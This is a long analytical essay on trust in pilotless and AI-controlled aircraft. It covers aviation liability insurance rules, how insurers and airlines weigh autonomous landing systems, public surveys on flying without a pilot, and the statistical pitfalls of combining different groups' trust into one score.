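The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 785/2004* (2004) requires operators to have liability insurance for every flight, and national authorities must not let an aircraft take off without evidence of adequate cover. Its exemptions include model aircraft under 20 kilograms, but it does not mention uncrewed aircraft. It sets amounts in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), a unit of the International Monetary Fund. The American rules are in eCFR's *Aircraft Accident Liability Insurance* (1981).

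| Minimum cover for a Caravan | European Union | United States, air taxi operator |
|---|---|---|
| Third parties, per accident | 7 million SDRs (over $9 million at 2025 exchange rates) | $300,000 for injuries and deaths, $100,000 for property |
| Each passenger, on a commercial flight | 250,000 SDRs | $75,000 |

An American commuter airline flying the same aircraft must have at least $2 million in third-party cover. The United States also lets carriers self-insure, under a plan to cover losses themselves instead of buying a policy. An insurer's refusal can therefore ground an operator in Europe, but an American operator with enough money to self-insure could still fly.

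The European minimum for third-party insurance on the Caravan is over 20 times the American minimum for an air taxi operator. The European minimum depends on weight because, as the European Commission (2008) explained, heavier aircraft can do more damage. It doesn't depend on how well the aircraft lands, so an operator that installs a better landing system still has to buy the same minimum.

Compulsory cover also limits what insurers can exclude. In the United States, insurers need the government's approval to exclude required liability cover, and they may not exclude accidents in which the operator broke a safety rule. In Europe, authorities may check that a policy's exclusions do not reduce cover below the required minimum, according to EU Monitor. An insurer that doubts that a system can land safely on snow can refuse to pay for the damaged aircraft, but it may still have to compensate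 a household whose roof the aircraft hits. If it considers that risk too high, it has to raise the premium or refuse the cover.

### Who pays when no pilot decides

The household usually doesn't have to show whether the software or the remote pilot was at fault. Under British law, air carriers are liable for injuries to passengers, and owners or long-term lessees for damage on the ground, without proof of fault. In *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), the final report of the review to which the IUA responded, the Law Commission expects this system to keep working for remotely piloted and autonomous aircraft.

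It is harder to determine who bears the loss after an operator's insurer has paid a claim. The insurer may try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but it generally has to show negligence or a product defect. That may be difficult if the mistake came from a neural network in which no engineer can point to a faulty line of code. The Law Commission thinks the law on manufacturers' liability needs a general review in light of AI, and began a project on this in 2025. Insurance Times reports that the IUA wants the law to divide liability clearly between operators, manufacturers and software developers.

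The Law Commission would keep a broad definition of a remote pilot that includes anyone able to intervene in the flight. Someone who oversees several aircraft and steps in only in exceptional cases would still be the pilot of each one. On commercial flights, this person would have the responsibilities of an airliner's commander. The rule would make it clear who is responsible, but that person may have had little chance of noticing a problem in time. If nobody can intervene, the flight is autonomous, and the Law Commission would transfer some of the pilot's duties to the operator.

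It also recommends that the government's review of drone insurance consider operational risk, access to data, and operations in which one pilot flies several aircraft. Some of the people consulted wanted insurance requirements to depend on an operation's overall risk instead of the aircraft's weight.

The FAA has proposed a similar shift for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. Global Aerospace's *Normalizing BVLOS (Beyond Visual Line of Sight)* explains that the proposed rule, Part 108, would move primary responsibility from the pilot to the operating organisation and would not require a certificated pilot. An underwriter would then have to judge the company's procedures instead of a pilot's experience. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule was still under federal review on 3 December.

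### An airline's decision

An airline also has to consider costs unrelated to safety. Suppose a landing and flight system would save $150,000 a year in crew costs per Caravan and cost $80,000 a year to lease and maintain. If it had as many accidents as crews do, the airline would gain $70,000 a year. Given the earlier expected accident loss of $60,000, half as many accidents would raise that gain to $100,000, and twice as many would cut it to $10,000. The staff may also object. Suppose their union will accept the system only if the airline hires extra supervisors, at $110,000 per aircraft.

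| What the airline believes about the system | Yearly gain without extra supervisors | Yearly gain with them |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many accidents as crews | $100,000 | −$10,000 |
| The same number | $70,000 | −$40,000 |
| Twice as many | $10,000 | −$100,000 |

The system is profitable without the extra supervisors even if the airline believes it is twice as dangerous as a crew, and unprofitable with them even if the airline believes it is twice as safe. The airline's decision would therefore not reveal what it believed in either case. The calculation counts deaths only as claims and ignores passengers who might leave after a crash, so a responsible airline would give accidents more weight. A regulator should also keep the more dangerous system out of service, but crew costs and labour agreements would affect the order.

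Insurance weakens the link further, because the airline pays a premium instead of most of the loss. If the system halves the accidents, the expected loss falls by $30,000 a year. After 20,000 accident-free hours, however, the insurer in the earlier example would lower its estimate by only $6,000, so the airline would at first receive little of the savings from choosing a safer system.

Orders can also contain conditions that have little to do with the aircraft's safety. Southwest's contract for the 737 MAX, for example, included a discount if pilots needed simulator training. An airline risks little if it can cancel without penalty when certification fails, and an airline owned by the manufacturer, as at Reliable Robotics, has other reasons to buy.

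How the airline uses the system after buying it reveals more about its trust than the purchase does. If it equips six Caravans but forbids automatic landings in winds above 10 knots, it probably trusts the system much less in strong winds. But the limit may come from the insurer or an agreement with the pilots. If the pilots dislike the system and keep taking over, the airline may lose the savings it expected from the system.

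### What a premium can reveal

The example of robotaxis suggests that insurance premiums can be a poor measure of safety. Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) reports a leading underwriter's warning that lower injury rates may not reduce robotaxi companies' liability losses in American courts. "Nuclear verdicts" are exceptionally large jury awards. If a robotaxi has half as many accidents but each costs twice as much in court, the expected loss is the same even though the car is twice as safe.

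Premiums can also rise for good and bad systems alike when insurance is scarce. The article on drones and cyber risk reports that, about five years earlier, aviation insurers and reinsurers began cutting the amounts that underwriters could commit.

An airline that wants to know how much an insurer trusts a system could ask for two quotes that differ only in whether the system or a pilot lands the aircraft. If the insurer quotes $85,000 for the system and $75,000 for the pilot, little of the $10,000 difference comes from the route, the legal minimum or the supply of cover, because these affect both quotes. But the insurer may still be charging some of it because it has little evidence about the system, or because a jury might punish a company more severely for a machine's mistake than for a pilot's.

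## How the public forms its trust

An insurer can demand test data before it covers an aircraft, but passengers seldom see such data, and they can learn almost nothing about how often aircraft crash from their own flights. Airliners have about one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights, so a passenger who takes ten flights a year for 50 years will almost certainly complete all 500 safely. If airliners were a hundred times as dangerous, she would still have about a 98% chance of doing so, so she cannot infer from her own experience which of the two risks she has faced. People who live under the route learn even less, because they only hear the aircraft pass.

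### Judging by substitutes

People instead judge by substitutes for the failure rate, such as a regulator's approval, the airline's name, a pilot's presence, experience with other automation, and news of accidents. A substitute is a good guide if it is much more common among safe aircraft than dangerous ones. As an invented example, suppose half of all pilotless designs are sound and half have a dangerous fault.

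| Substitute | Sound designs that have it | Faulty designs that have it | Chance that a design with it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate from a strict regulator | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| Certificate from a regulator that relies on the manufacturer's word | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Order from a well-known airline | 40% | 20% | 67% |
| Remote pilot in a smart uniform | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The two certificates may look identical to a passenger, and before the 737 MAX crashes few passengers had reason to ask which kind they were relying on. EASA's *Urban Air Mobility Survey Evaluation Report*, which McKinsey prepared from a survey in early 2021, found that people in six European urban areas did not clearly distinguish between regulators at different levels, from local to European. Their trust in regulators had little resolution, which is understandable in people who have never dealt with any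 of them.

*Autonomous Airliners Anytime Soon?* (Vance, Bird and Tiffin, 2019) reports an experiment at St. Louis University in October 2013 that compared several substitutes. Each of 1,506 people read one of 16 versions of a story about future air travel, then gave the probability that they would fly on an airliner without pilots. The versions differed in eight features, each with a more and a less favourable form. The table shows the change in the share of people who put their probability above 50%.

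| Feature, in its more favourable form | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Integrity of the airline | +5.0 |
| Sophistication of the automation | +4.9 |
| Response of the air transport system to disruptions | +4.8 |
| Years of uneventful pilotless cargo flights | +2.4 |
| Ticket discount | +2.2 |
| Regulatory structure | −0.3 (not significant) |
| Safety record of pilotless cargo flights | −1.2 |
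| Life insurance for passengers | −4.5 |

Years of uneventful cargo flights are the most direct evidence of safety in this list, yet they had only half the effect of the airline's integrity. The comparison is rough because each effect depends on how much the favourable and unfavourable versions differed. Vance and colleagues also think their wording made even the favourable version of the cargo safety record sound bad.

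In the oddest result, people were less willing to fly when the airline promised $60 million in insurance per passenger than when it promised $6 million. The larger promise should have been reassuring, because an airline that expected many crashes could hardly afford it. Vance and colleagues suspect that people did not believe promises of such large sums. The promise may also have made them think about dying.

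An airline's reputation is good evidence of how well it does its own work, such as maintaining aircraft and training staff. A well-known airline also has more to lose from a crash. But it earned its reputation with pilots aboard, so that reputation is weaker evidence about new landing software that another company wrote.

### A pilot's presence

In EASA's survey, 75% of people were interested in trying an air taxi with a pilot aboard and 43% in trying one without, although EASA told them to assume that the authorities had certified both. The gap was larger in an American survey from 2011. According to Vance and colleagues, about 13% of the aircraft traders and university staff who took part supported a fully automated airliner, and 78% supported one with a backup pilot.

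A pilot on board is a good sign if the pilot has the time, information and practice to correct a failure. Passengers may also find it reassuring that the pilot shares their risk. Neither the ability to correct a failure nor the shared risk makes the pilot a reliable monitor, as the experiments on complacency showed. A pilot's presence can even be a sign of doubt about the automation, since regulators require safety pilots on aircraft not yet shown to be safe without them.

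People's trust may also depend on a pilot's appearance. In *Evaluating and Enhancing User Trust in Urban Air Mobility Autonomous Passenger Systems* (Johnson, 2025), 40 people took two simulated air taxi flights. The first had no display. On the second, each person had one of four displays: flight information, a remote pilot's voice, a video of a professionally dressed remote pilot, or a video of a casually dressed one. Those who saw the professionally dressed pilot reported significantly higher trust in the aircraft. They also knew more about what the flight was doing.

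With about ten people per display, the size of the effect is uncertain. But if it is real, a company could raise trust in a dangerous aircraft by dressing its remote pilots better. Johnson recommends that designers use such cues to improve passengers' trust, but did not test whether that trust was too low.

### Other automation and news of accidents

Experience with one automatic system is a good guide to another if the two would fail for similar reasons. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* reports that most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains, especially with a member of staff aboard. But trains run on tracks and can usually stop when something goes wrong, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land, so a good record on the Underground is weak evidence about air taxis. Robotaxis are a closer comparison in one respect, because their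 cameras are more like a learned runway detector, but they can also pull over when something goes wrong.

News reports usually describe accidents without giving the number of flights that ended safely. One crash in a new design's first 1,000 flights is strong evidence that the design is far more dangerous than an airliner, but one crash in 10 million flights is not. A crash of a different design matters only if the two designs share something, such as a battery, a supplier or a regulator.

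An accident can affect an unrelated aircraft, as events in China in 2026 illustrate. In late June, a piloted light aircraft had a serious accident there. EHang makes a different kind of aircraft, the EH216-S, which is small and electric, takes off vertically and carries passengers without a pilot. *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (吴, 2026) reports that EHang's chief executive, Hu Huazhi, blamed regulators' caution after the accident for a delay in approving commercial passenger flights in Hefei. Caixin's *监管收紧致载人业务前景不明 亿航撤回6亿元年营收指引* (2026) also reports that regulators had become more cautious about the whole low-altitude industry since late June.

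But the accident cannot be the whole explanation. EHang had planned to start selling tickets to the public in March, according to 凤凰网安徽's *亿航智能裁员风波背后* (2026), so the service was already three months late when the accident happened. EHang was also withdrawing its revenue forecast, which gave it a reason to point to an outside cause.

The Chinese case concerns regulators, and it is unclear how the public reacted. Measuring the public's reaction would require asking comparable groups the same question before and after an accident, and no such pair of polls on pilotless passenger aircraft seems to exist. Whether even a large drop in willingness to fly was an overreaction would depend on how much the accident revealed about the aircraft respondents were asked about.

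### What surveys have found

In surveys, the share of respondents willing to fly without a pilot has ranged from about 10% to 78%. *Public not so scared of autonomous aircraft* (Creedy, 2019) reports a large survey by Ansys, an engineering software company. *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* (2025), from Kingston University London, reports a smaller, more recent one.

| Survey | People asked | Question | Result |
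|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis University, October 2013 | 1,506, mostly in aviation, science or mathematics | Probability of flying on a pilotless airliner, after reading a story about the future | 44% above even |
| UBS, April–May 2017 | 7,940 in the US, UK, France, Germany and Australia | How likely they were to take a pilotless flight | 17% likely, 54% unlikely |
| Vance and colleagues, mid-2018 | 1,021 Americans on a website for paid online tasks | Probability of flying on a pilotless airliner in the foreseeable future | 53% above even |
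| Ansys, April–May 2019 | 22,041 adults in 11 markets | Whether they would fly in an autonomous aircraft | 70% in their lifetime, 58% within ten years |
| EASA, early 2021 | Residents of six European urban areas | Interest in trying a certified air taxi without a pilot | 43% agreed |
| Kingston, 2025 | 312 passengers, 93% of them aged 18 to 34 | Whether they would board a pilotless aircraft | 23% would, 61% unlikely |

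Some web pages present the UBS survey as new, although the bank collected the answers in 2017. *1 in 2 People Say They Won't Fly* (Nusca, 2017) presents the 54% who called themselves "somewhat" or "very" unlikely to take a pilotless flight as people who refuse to board. But someone who is somewhat unlikely to take a pilotless flight might still do so if the next flight with a pilot left six hours later.

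The Kingston study shows the clearest effect of wording. In it, 78% of respondents said they were likely or highly likely to consider flying without a pilot if pilotless aircraft had a better safety record than piloted ones. Without that condition, 23% of the same respondents were willing. Both answers are reasonable, because no pilotless airliner had such a record at the time.

In the Ansys survey, fewer than 10% of people knew how much of a flight the autopilot handles. After hearing that a pilot had controlled only the first and last ten minutes of their most recent flight, 36% said they would feel safer on an autonomous aircraft. But pilots on those flights watched the autopilot and could take over, so the flights are poor evidence about how safe it is to fly without pilots.

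Small differences in wording also affect comparisons within a survey. EASA concluded that pedestrians feel safer under a piloted air taxi than under a delivery drone. But it had asked people whether they would "feel safe" with drones above them and whether they "accept the fact" that air taxis could fly there, which a person can do without feeling safe.

A longer time horizon also raises the figures. A 20-year-old who expects to fly without a pilot at some point in her life may be thinking of an aircraft built in 2060. Her answer is partly a forecast of technical progress and doesn't necessarily mean she trusts current aircraft.

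Price seems to matter less than airlines might hope. Half of the people in the UBS survey would not buy a ticket for a pilotless flight even if it were cheaper. In the St. Louis experiment, the larger discount added only about two percentage points, and Vance and colleagues suggest that a low price can also make people suspect poor quality. When EASA asked about an air taxi that costs 25% to 50% more than a road taxi and takes half the time, 49% said they were likely to use it. EASA did not specify whether the air taxi had a pilot, so the result is not directly comparable with the 43% for pilotless air taxis.

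The choice of participants can change a survey's result as much as the choice of question. More than 80% of 18- to 24-year-olds in the Ansys survey were willing to fly autonomously, compared with 45% of people aged 65 or older. At these rates, about 77% of a sample would be willing if it had nine people from the younger group for each one from the older group, and about 63% if it had equal numbers. Enthusiasm for aviation doesn't necessarily make people more willing. Of the 355 readers of an aviation news site who took part in the St. Louis survey, 36% put their probability above 50%, compared with 44% of all participants, according to AVweb's *Research*.

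Even one survey can yield several figures. In the St. Louis survey, people gave an average probability of 31% before reading the story and 43% afterwards. The researchers also estimated 32.8% for the American population, after adjusting for age and profession and accounting for earlier answers.

Vance and colleagues draw a rising curve through six surveys from 2003 to 2018 and conclude that willingness to fly has increased. The surveys asked different questions of different people, so the curve is weak evidence of a change in public opinion. Two American surveys from mid-2018 differ by more than opinion can have changed in a few months. In one, 53% of online workers thought they would probably fly without a pilot. In the other, by the pilots' union ALPA, 81% opposed, on safety grounds, removing pilots from the cockpit.

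### From an answer to a boarding pass

Trust is only one influence on whether people want to fly on AI-controlled aircraft. In *Passenger acceptance of AI-controlled flight operations*, Durmuşçelebi (2026) analysed the answers of 258 people using structural equation modelling, which estimates how attitudes are related when they can be measured only through survey questions. People with more trust perceived less risk and found AI-controlled flight more useful. Perceived usefulness was the strongest predictor of intention to fly. Perceived ease of use did not contribute to that intention, perhaps because passengers have nothing to operate.

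If the model is right, some people might decline an air taxi just because they have no use for one. But the model only describes how people's answers relate to each other, so it cannot show that trust causes the intention to fly in an air taxi. Someone excited about pilotless flight may rate it as trustworthy, useful and low in risk because of that excitement.

People can also act differently from how they tell pollsters they would. Someone who says she would fly may change her mind when she sees the empty cockpit, while someone who says she would not may board if everyone else does and she would otherwise have to wait overnight at the airport.

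There is a little evidence of behaviour from Hefei, where EHang's local joint venture has held a certificate for pilotless passenger flights since 2025. In September 2026, an EHang executive said the company had completed over 5,000 such flights there (闫, 2026, *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*). A month earlier, *活力中国调研行|科幻成真！合肥骆岗公园“空中飞的”开展商业化试运行* (大皖新闻, 2026) gave a total of over 3,000 for Hefei and Guangzhou together, so the two figures may count different kinds of flight.

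People have flown without a pilot, but they were not a sample of the public. The operator told 大皖新闻 that the trial flights were mainly for invited customers and journalists, and 凤凰网安徽 also lists EHang staff. Staff may find it awkward to refuse, and journalists get a story by flying. 吴 reports an average satisfaction score of 4.94 out of 5, but this excludes everyone who declined to fly. The number of people who turned down an invitation would be a better indicator of public trust.

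Once tickets are on sale, full flights would still not show that most people trust pilotless aircraft. Vance and colleagues treat 50% acceptance as a minimum for early adoption, but a single service can fill its seats with much less. If 1,000 people a day want to travel a route and 17% of them will fly without a pilot, those 170 people are enough to fill a 150-seat aircraft, and the other 830 can travel with a competitor.

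Orders for drone deliveries are even weaker evidence of trust, because the customer is not on board. In EASA's survey, 64% of people were likely to use drone delivery at about twice the usual shipping fee, but only 56% would feel safe with the drones overhead, so some people would apparently use the service without feeling safe under the drones.

### When refusal is a mistake

A person who refuses to board because she thinks the aircraft is likely to crash is making a calibration error only if the evidence shows that her estimate is too high. 吴 reports that EHang's EH216 series has made nearly 100,000 safe flights. If those flights were all comparable to the one she is considering, the 3/T rule puts the accident rate below about one per 33,000 flights, with 95% confidence. On that evidence, she would be wrong to believe that one flight in 100 crashes. The limit is still 75 to 90 times the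 rate of fatal airliner crashes. The true rate may be much lower, but she is not making a mistake if she declines a sightseeing flight because nobody has shown it to be as safe as an airliner.

Other people may accept the safety figures and still want someone on board who is accountable. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners were uncomfortable with self-driving cars but tended to believe they would one day be as safe as cars with human drivers. Some of the discomfort may be about today's cars, but it may also come from reasons unrelated to crash rates, such as wanting somebody to deal with a fire or a violent passenger, or objecting to a machine making decisions about people's lives. In the Kingston study, 26% of participants named people losing control to robots and AI as a concern about technology, and 24% named job losses, neither of which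 a lower failure rate would address.

The Kingston study's two questions give a rough idea of how these reasons divide. The share of participants unlikely to fly fell from 61% to 19% when the question assumed a better safety record than human pilots have. Many of those who changed their answer were probably waiting for evidence. The remaining 19% may have had other objections or may not have believed such a record was possible. The participants were too young as a group for these shares to apply to passengers in general.

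People on the ground have a further reason to object, since nobody has asked for their consent. In EASA's survey, 70% accepted air taxis with pilots flying above them, and 44% accepted air taxis without pilots. Noise was among the top three concerns about air taxis for 38% of people, the environment for 38% and safety for 37%. A household might correctly estimate that an air taxi will hit its roof once in ten million years and still oppose 60 flights a day over its garden, because it would bear the noise and a small risk for other people's journeys.

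Passengers cannot estimate failure rates themselves, so calibrated public trust would mean relying on a regulator or an airline to the extent that it has earned their trust. They should judge a design safer as it builds up a record in the conditions they would fly in, and less safe if an investigation finds that the regulator missed a fault. Some people may still be unwilling to fly even if their trust is calibrated.

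## Whether the trust of different groups can be combined

Passengers, pilots, insurers and regulators form their trust differently, but someone planning a pilotless cargo service may want a single number for their combined trust. A manufacturer could use it to decide when to launch, a minister to compare regions, and a regulator to check whether people's beliefs match the evidence.

These users need to know different things. The manufacturer wants to know whether anybody will stop the service, and it couldn't tell from an average of 0.7 out of 1 that the pilots are about to refuse to work with the system. The minister may care most about how many residents object. The regulator has to know which group's trust is mistaken, and whether it is too high or too low.

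### Different objects, scales and stakes

Trust scores from different groups can be combined sensibly only if they measure trust in the same thing. When people say they trust the Caravan, a pilot may mean its landing system, an insurer the manufacturer, and a passenger the FAA.

For *Trustworthy Airspaces of the Future* (2024), Cameron, McBride and colleagues interviewed 13 experts on managing drone traffic. The experts' trust in the technology was typically very high, but they trusted regulators and drone users much less. An average of the three would suggest moderate trust in drone traffic, but better drones would not help an overworked regulator. Some experts took a drone traffic system to mean a service for drones alone, while others meant an automated system that would eventually replace today's air traffic control. Researchers and regulators tended to think the technical problems were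 the easy ones, while engineers and practitioners tended to think the social problems were.

People also mean different things by "trust". Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024), in *Trust equals less death*, interviewed ten people in defence and security. Junior staff, mostly in the army, tended to describe trust as handing a task over completely. Pilots and others who make their own decisions tended to trust a system only if they kept control of it. If a soldier and a pilot both rate their trust at 6 out of 7, the soldier may be willing to leave the machine unsupervised, while the pilot may be willing to let it fly only if she can take over at any moment. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these differences are.

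Trust results measured on different scales can't be converted into each other. In EASA's 2021 survey of the public, 83% had a positive initial attitude to urban air mobility and 71% were ready to try it, according to International Airport Review. A later EASA survey of aviation professionals found an average trust rating of 4.28 on a scale from 1 to 7. With that average, anywhere from 9% to 82% of the ratings could be above the scale's midpoint, so we can't tell from these results which group trusts more.

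Even groups with identical beliefs may act differently, because an insurer can charge for a risk that a passenger may sensibly refuse.

### Agreement based on the same evidence

Approval of a system from four groups seems more reassuring than approval from one, but how much more depends on where the groups got their evidence.

Suppose four groups each estimate a 50% probability that a landing system meets its target. Each then sees evidence that raises its estimate to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If each group ran its own independent tests, the combined odds are (7/3)⁴, about 30 to 1, or a probability of 97%. If all four read the same test report from the manufacturer, the probability is still 70%.

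Aviation is often closer to the second case. With the 737 MAX, for example, airlines and passengers relied on the FAA, which relied on Boeing. One person told Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard, "I trust something because I'm told to." A survey that counts both him and his commander may be counting the commander's opinion twice. The reasoning can also become circular if a regulator treats public trust as a reason to approve an aircraft and the public trusts the aircraft because the regulator approved it.

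*Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) deals with a similar problem in telecommunications. It proposes a score for software agents that starts at 100 and falls when something goes wrong. If one cause, such as a corrupted update, triggers two penalties within 60 seconds, only the larger one counts. The network can apply this rule because it logs what each agent did. There is no such record of why pilots or passengers changed their minds, but researchers could at least ask each group which tests it had seen and whose judgement it had relied on.

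### An average that is exactly right

Even if every group estimates the same thing on the same scale, an average can hide their mistakes. In a hypothetical example, the evidence warrants a 0.7 probability that the landing system meets its target, and four groups give their own estimates.

| Group | Estimate | Gap from the warranted level | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.95 | +0.25 | It gives each remote supervisor too many aircraft |
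| Pilots | 0.45 | −0.25 | They take over landings that the system would have flown better |
| Regulator | 0.70 | 0 | None |
| Insurer | 0.70 | 0 | None |

The airline over-trusts the system and the pilots under-trust it, but the mean is exactly 0.7, so someone who saw only the mean would think that trust was perfectly calibrated. The two errors do not offset each other in operation, because needless takeovers do not help a supervisor who has too many aircraft to watch.

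The mean can also become less accurate when one group's trust becomes more accurate. If the pilots study the evidence and raise their estimate to 0.7, the mean rises to 0.76. An agency that wanted to keep the mean at 0.7 would have a reason to leave the pilots misinformed.

### When majorities contradict each other

Groups sometimes have to give a yes-or-no answer instead of a probability. Suppose a regulator, an insurer and an airline form a panel to decide whether a new service is safe enough. They agree that it is safe enough only if the system meets its target and a human can intervene in time when it fails.

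| | The system meets its target | A human can intervene in time | The service is safe enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insurer | Yes | No | No |
| Airline | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel approves the service if it votes on the two conditions and draws the conclusion from the results, but refuses it if it votes on the conclusion directly. Each member has reasoned consistently, but the majority views contradict each other.

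This is the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, illustrate it with a court of three judges who must decide whether a contract existed, whether the defendant broke it and whether the defendant is therefore liable. They proved that the difficulty isn't confined to majority voting. No procedure can guarantee group judgements that are complete, consistent and include everything that follows from them, if it also has to meet three conditions:

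- It works for every combination of rational views that the members might hold.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It treats every proposition alike, so that the group's answer on each depends only on the members' answers on it, by the same rule.

The result was the first of a long list of such theorems, according to Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*.

A group can escape the dilemma by giving up one of these requirements. It can give one member authority over the others, roughly as the law does when it lets a regulator decide. It can also derive its conclusion from the votes on the conditions, but the panel would then approve a service that two of its three members consider unsafe. That seems a poor rule for safety, since the insurer and the airline have each identified a different possible flaw, and the service is unsafe if either is right.

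Another option is to require a larger majority. For three linked propositions, List and Pettit's threshold is more than two thirds, so a panel of three would have to be unanimous. Here the panel would not reach a view on any of the propositions. An aircraft that needs approval can't fly without a decision, so in practice this would have amounted to refusing the service.

The contradiction also disappears if the members differ only in how cautious they are. If the regulator accepted both conditions, the insurer accepted only the first and the airline accepted neither, the majority would agree with the insurer on every question. Discussion might bring a panel closer to this pattern, but it can't give an insurer and an airline the same concerns.

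List and Pettit's theorem doesn't cover degrees of confidence. Suppose each "yes" on a condition stands for a probability of 0.9 and each "no" for 0.2, and every member treats the two conditions as independent. The members' own estimates that the service is safe enough are then 0.81, 0.18 and 0.18, which average 0.39. If the panel instead averages the estimates for each condition and multiplies the results, it gets 0.44. These two results are closer than a yes and a no, but the panel still has to choose whether to average the members' final estimates or their estimates for each condition. Dietrich and List have studied the approach that starts from the conditions, or premises.

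### EASA's survey of professionals

EASA has produced a single figure from a survey of 231 aviation professionals, reported in *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025). The agency sent the survey to its AI community and advertised it online. Participants had to work in aviation and either work with an AI-based system or be affected by one.

The survey was open for three weeks and closed in January 2024, so the answers are almost three years old. EASA's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* dates it to 2024/2025. Dron's *Sector Specialists Wary About AI Impact, EASA Survey Reveals* reports that the agency released the results on 4 September 2025. About 80% of participants worked in industry and 17% for national aviation authorities. The average weighted the groups by these proportions, although nobody had chosen them as weights.

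Participants imagined themselves in eight situations and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7.

| Scenario | What participants were asked to trust | Trust | Average of the three ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors measure a lone pilot's workload | That the data stay private | 3.86 | 4.18 |
| AI starts a go-around | That it is at least as safe as manual flying | 4.50 | 4.46 |
| AI inspects an aircraft's structure | That its output is sound enough to judge airworthiness | 4.19 | 4.36 |
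| AI assigns airport gates | That it treats airlines fairly | 4.67 | 4.88 |
| AI plans crew rosters | That it recognises personal constraints | 4.68 | 4.56 |
| AI checks radio calls for misunderstandings | That the data stay private and nobody misuses them | 4.11 | 4.43 |
| Controllers take over after a cyberattack on the AI | Their own skills without the AI | 3.69 | 3.62 |
| AI controls traffic alongside a human planner | That it is as safe as a human controller | 4.59 | 4.71 |

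Only some of these questions are about how well an AI system does a safety task. In the cyberattack scenario, the score for AI rises when a controller is more confident in working without AI.

EASA averaged the ratings across the scenarios to get 4.58 for comfort, 4.34 for acceptance and 4.28 for trust. It then averaged these three figures to get 4.4. Berlenga calls the result an ethics-based assessment, and Waller's presentation for EASA, *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, placed it on an "ethical scale". Aerospace Testing International then reported 4.4 as professionals' average acceptance of AI, so readers of that article couldn't tell that the figure also included comfort and trust.

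Berlenga puts the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale at 3.5, but it is 4. The overall result is therefore 0.4 above neutral, not 0.9, and trust in the privacy of pilots' medical data is slightly below neutral.

The individual answers suggest that most professionals had an opinion and disagreed with each other, although the report also interprets the middling averages as a sign that professionals have no clear opinion. Acceptance of the automatic go-around averaged 4.27, close to "no opinion", but only 16% of those who answered chose that option. Half leaned towards accepting the system and 34% towards rejecting it.

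171 participants (74%) rejected at least one scenario, although the report's summary gives the figure as two thirds. Different people rejected different scenarios, and the share of raters who rejected any one scenario ranged from 20% to 49%, never a majority. The 74% may be too low, because between 10% and 25% of participants left each rating question blank.

EASA plans to use the survey in its guidance and rules on AI. The detailed answers are more useful for that than the overall average of 4.4. For example, among the comments from people who rejected the automatic go-around, 49 were requests for human oversight and 35 were about accountability. A designer can address the first concern with a better override, and a regulator can address the second by specifying who is responsible. Neither could tell what to change from the average. Like other trust scores, the average also can't show whether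 professionals trust AI too much.

### Comparing the methods

The following table applies the main methods to the earlier estimates of 0.95, 0.45, 0.7 and 0.7, with equal weights where a method needs them.

| Method | Result | What it assumes | Who sets the weights | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of trust scores | 0.70 | Scores mean the same in every group, and high ones make up for low ones | Whoever commissions the score | Has average trust changed since last year? |
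| Linear opinion pool | 0.70 | Every group estimates the probability of the same event | The groups or the decision-maker | What estimate gives each group a say? |
| Logarithmic opinion pool | 0.75 | As above, and the groups have largely the same information | The groups or the decision-maker | What estimate combines several readings of the same evidence? |
| Lowest score | 0.45 | Any group can block deployment, and all require the same level | Nobody | Which group is most likely to stop the service? |
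| Table of gaps | +0.25, −0.25, 0, 0 | Someone can estimate the warranted level | Nobody | Whose trust needs correcting, and in which direction? |

A weighted average of questionnaire scores and a linear pool of probabilities use the same arithmetic, and in both the weights can decide the result. The same opinions give 0.75 if the airline gets 40% of the weight and the other groups 20% each, but 0.65 if the pilots get the 40% instead. Weighting by group size favours passengers, weighting by expertise favours regulators, and weighting by possible harm favours the people on board and on the ground. Choosing the weights is a political decision about whose opinion should count, so a manufacturer shouldn't make it alone.

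Simple averages have advantages. The telecommunications paper uses a linear score because companies that share it must be able to agree on how it is calculated. Linear pooling also often beats more sophisticated methods in forecasting, according to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*. But forecasters can check their methods against what happened, while the true failure rate of a new landing system may stay unknown for years. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that linear pooling can be justified "procedurally", as a fair way to give everyone a say, but not "epistemically", as a good way to find the truth.

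A logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the odds. The four groups' odds are 19, 0.82, 2.33 and 2.33 to 1, which gives pooled odds of 3.03 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. If a test result doubles every group's odds, the logarithmic pool rises to 0.86 whether the groups update their estimates before or after pooling. The linear pool rises to 0.81 if they update first and 0.82 if they pool first. *Support for Geometric Pooling* argues that the geometric method's compatibility with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for learning from evidence, favours it even under more general assumptions.

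The weakness of the logarithmic pool is that a very confident group can dominate the result. If the airline raises its estimate from 0.95 to 0.999, the logarithmic pool rises from 0.75 to 0.89, while the linear pool rises only from 0.70 to 0.71. If any group puts the probability at zero, the logarithmic pool is also zero.

Neither method accounts for whether the groups share evidence. Four estimates of 0.7 produce 0.7 under both, which is right if all the groups read the same report but much too low if they ran separate tests. For this reason, Dietrich criticises using either method to combine information that different people hold. Multiplying the odds, as in the calculation that gave 97%, suits private information. But an insurer may have seen the manufacturer's test results as well as its own claims data, so someone still has to judge how much of the evidence overlaps.

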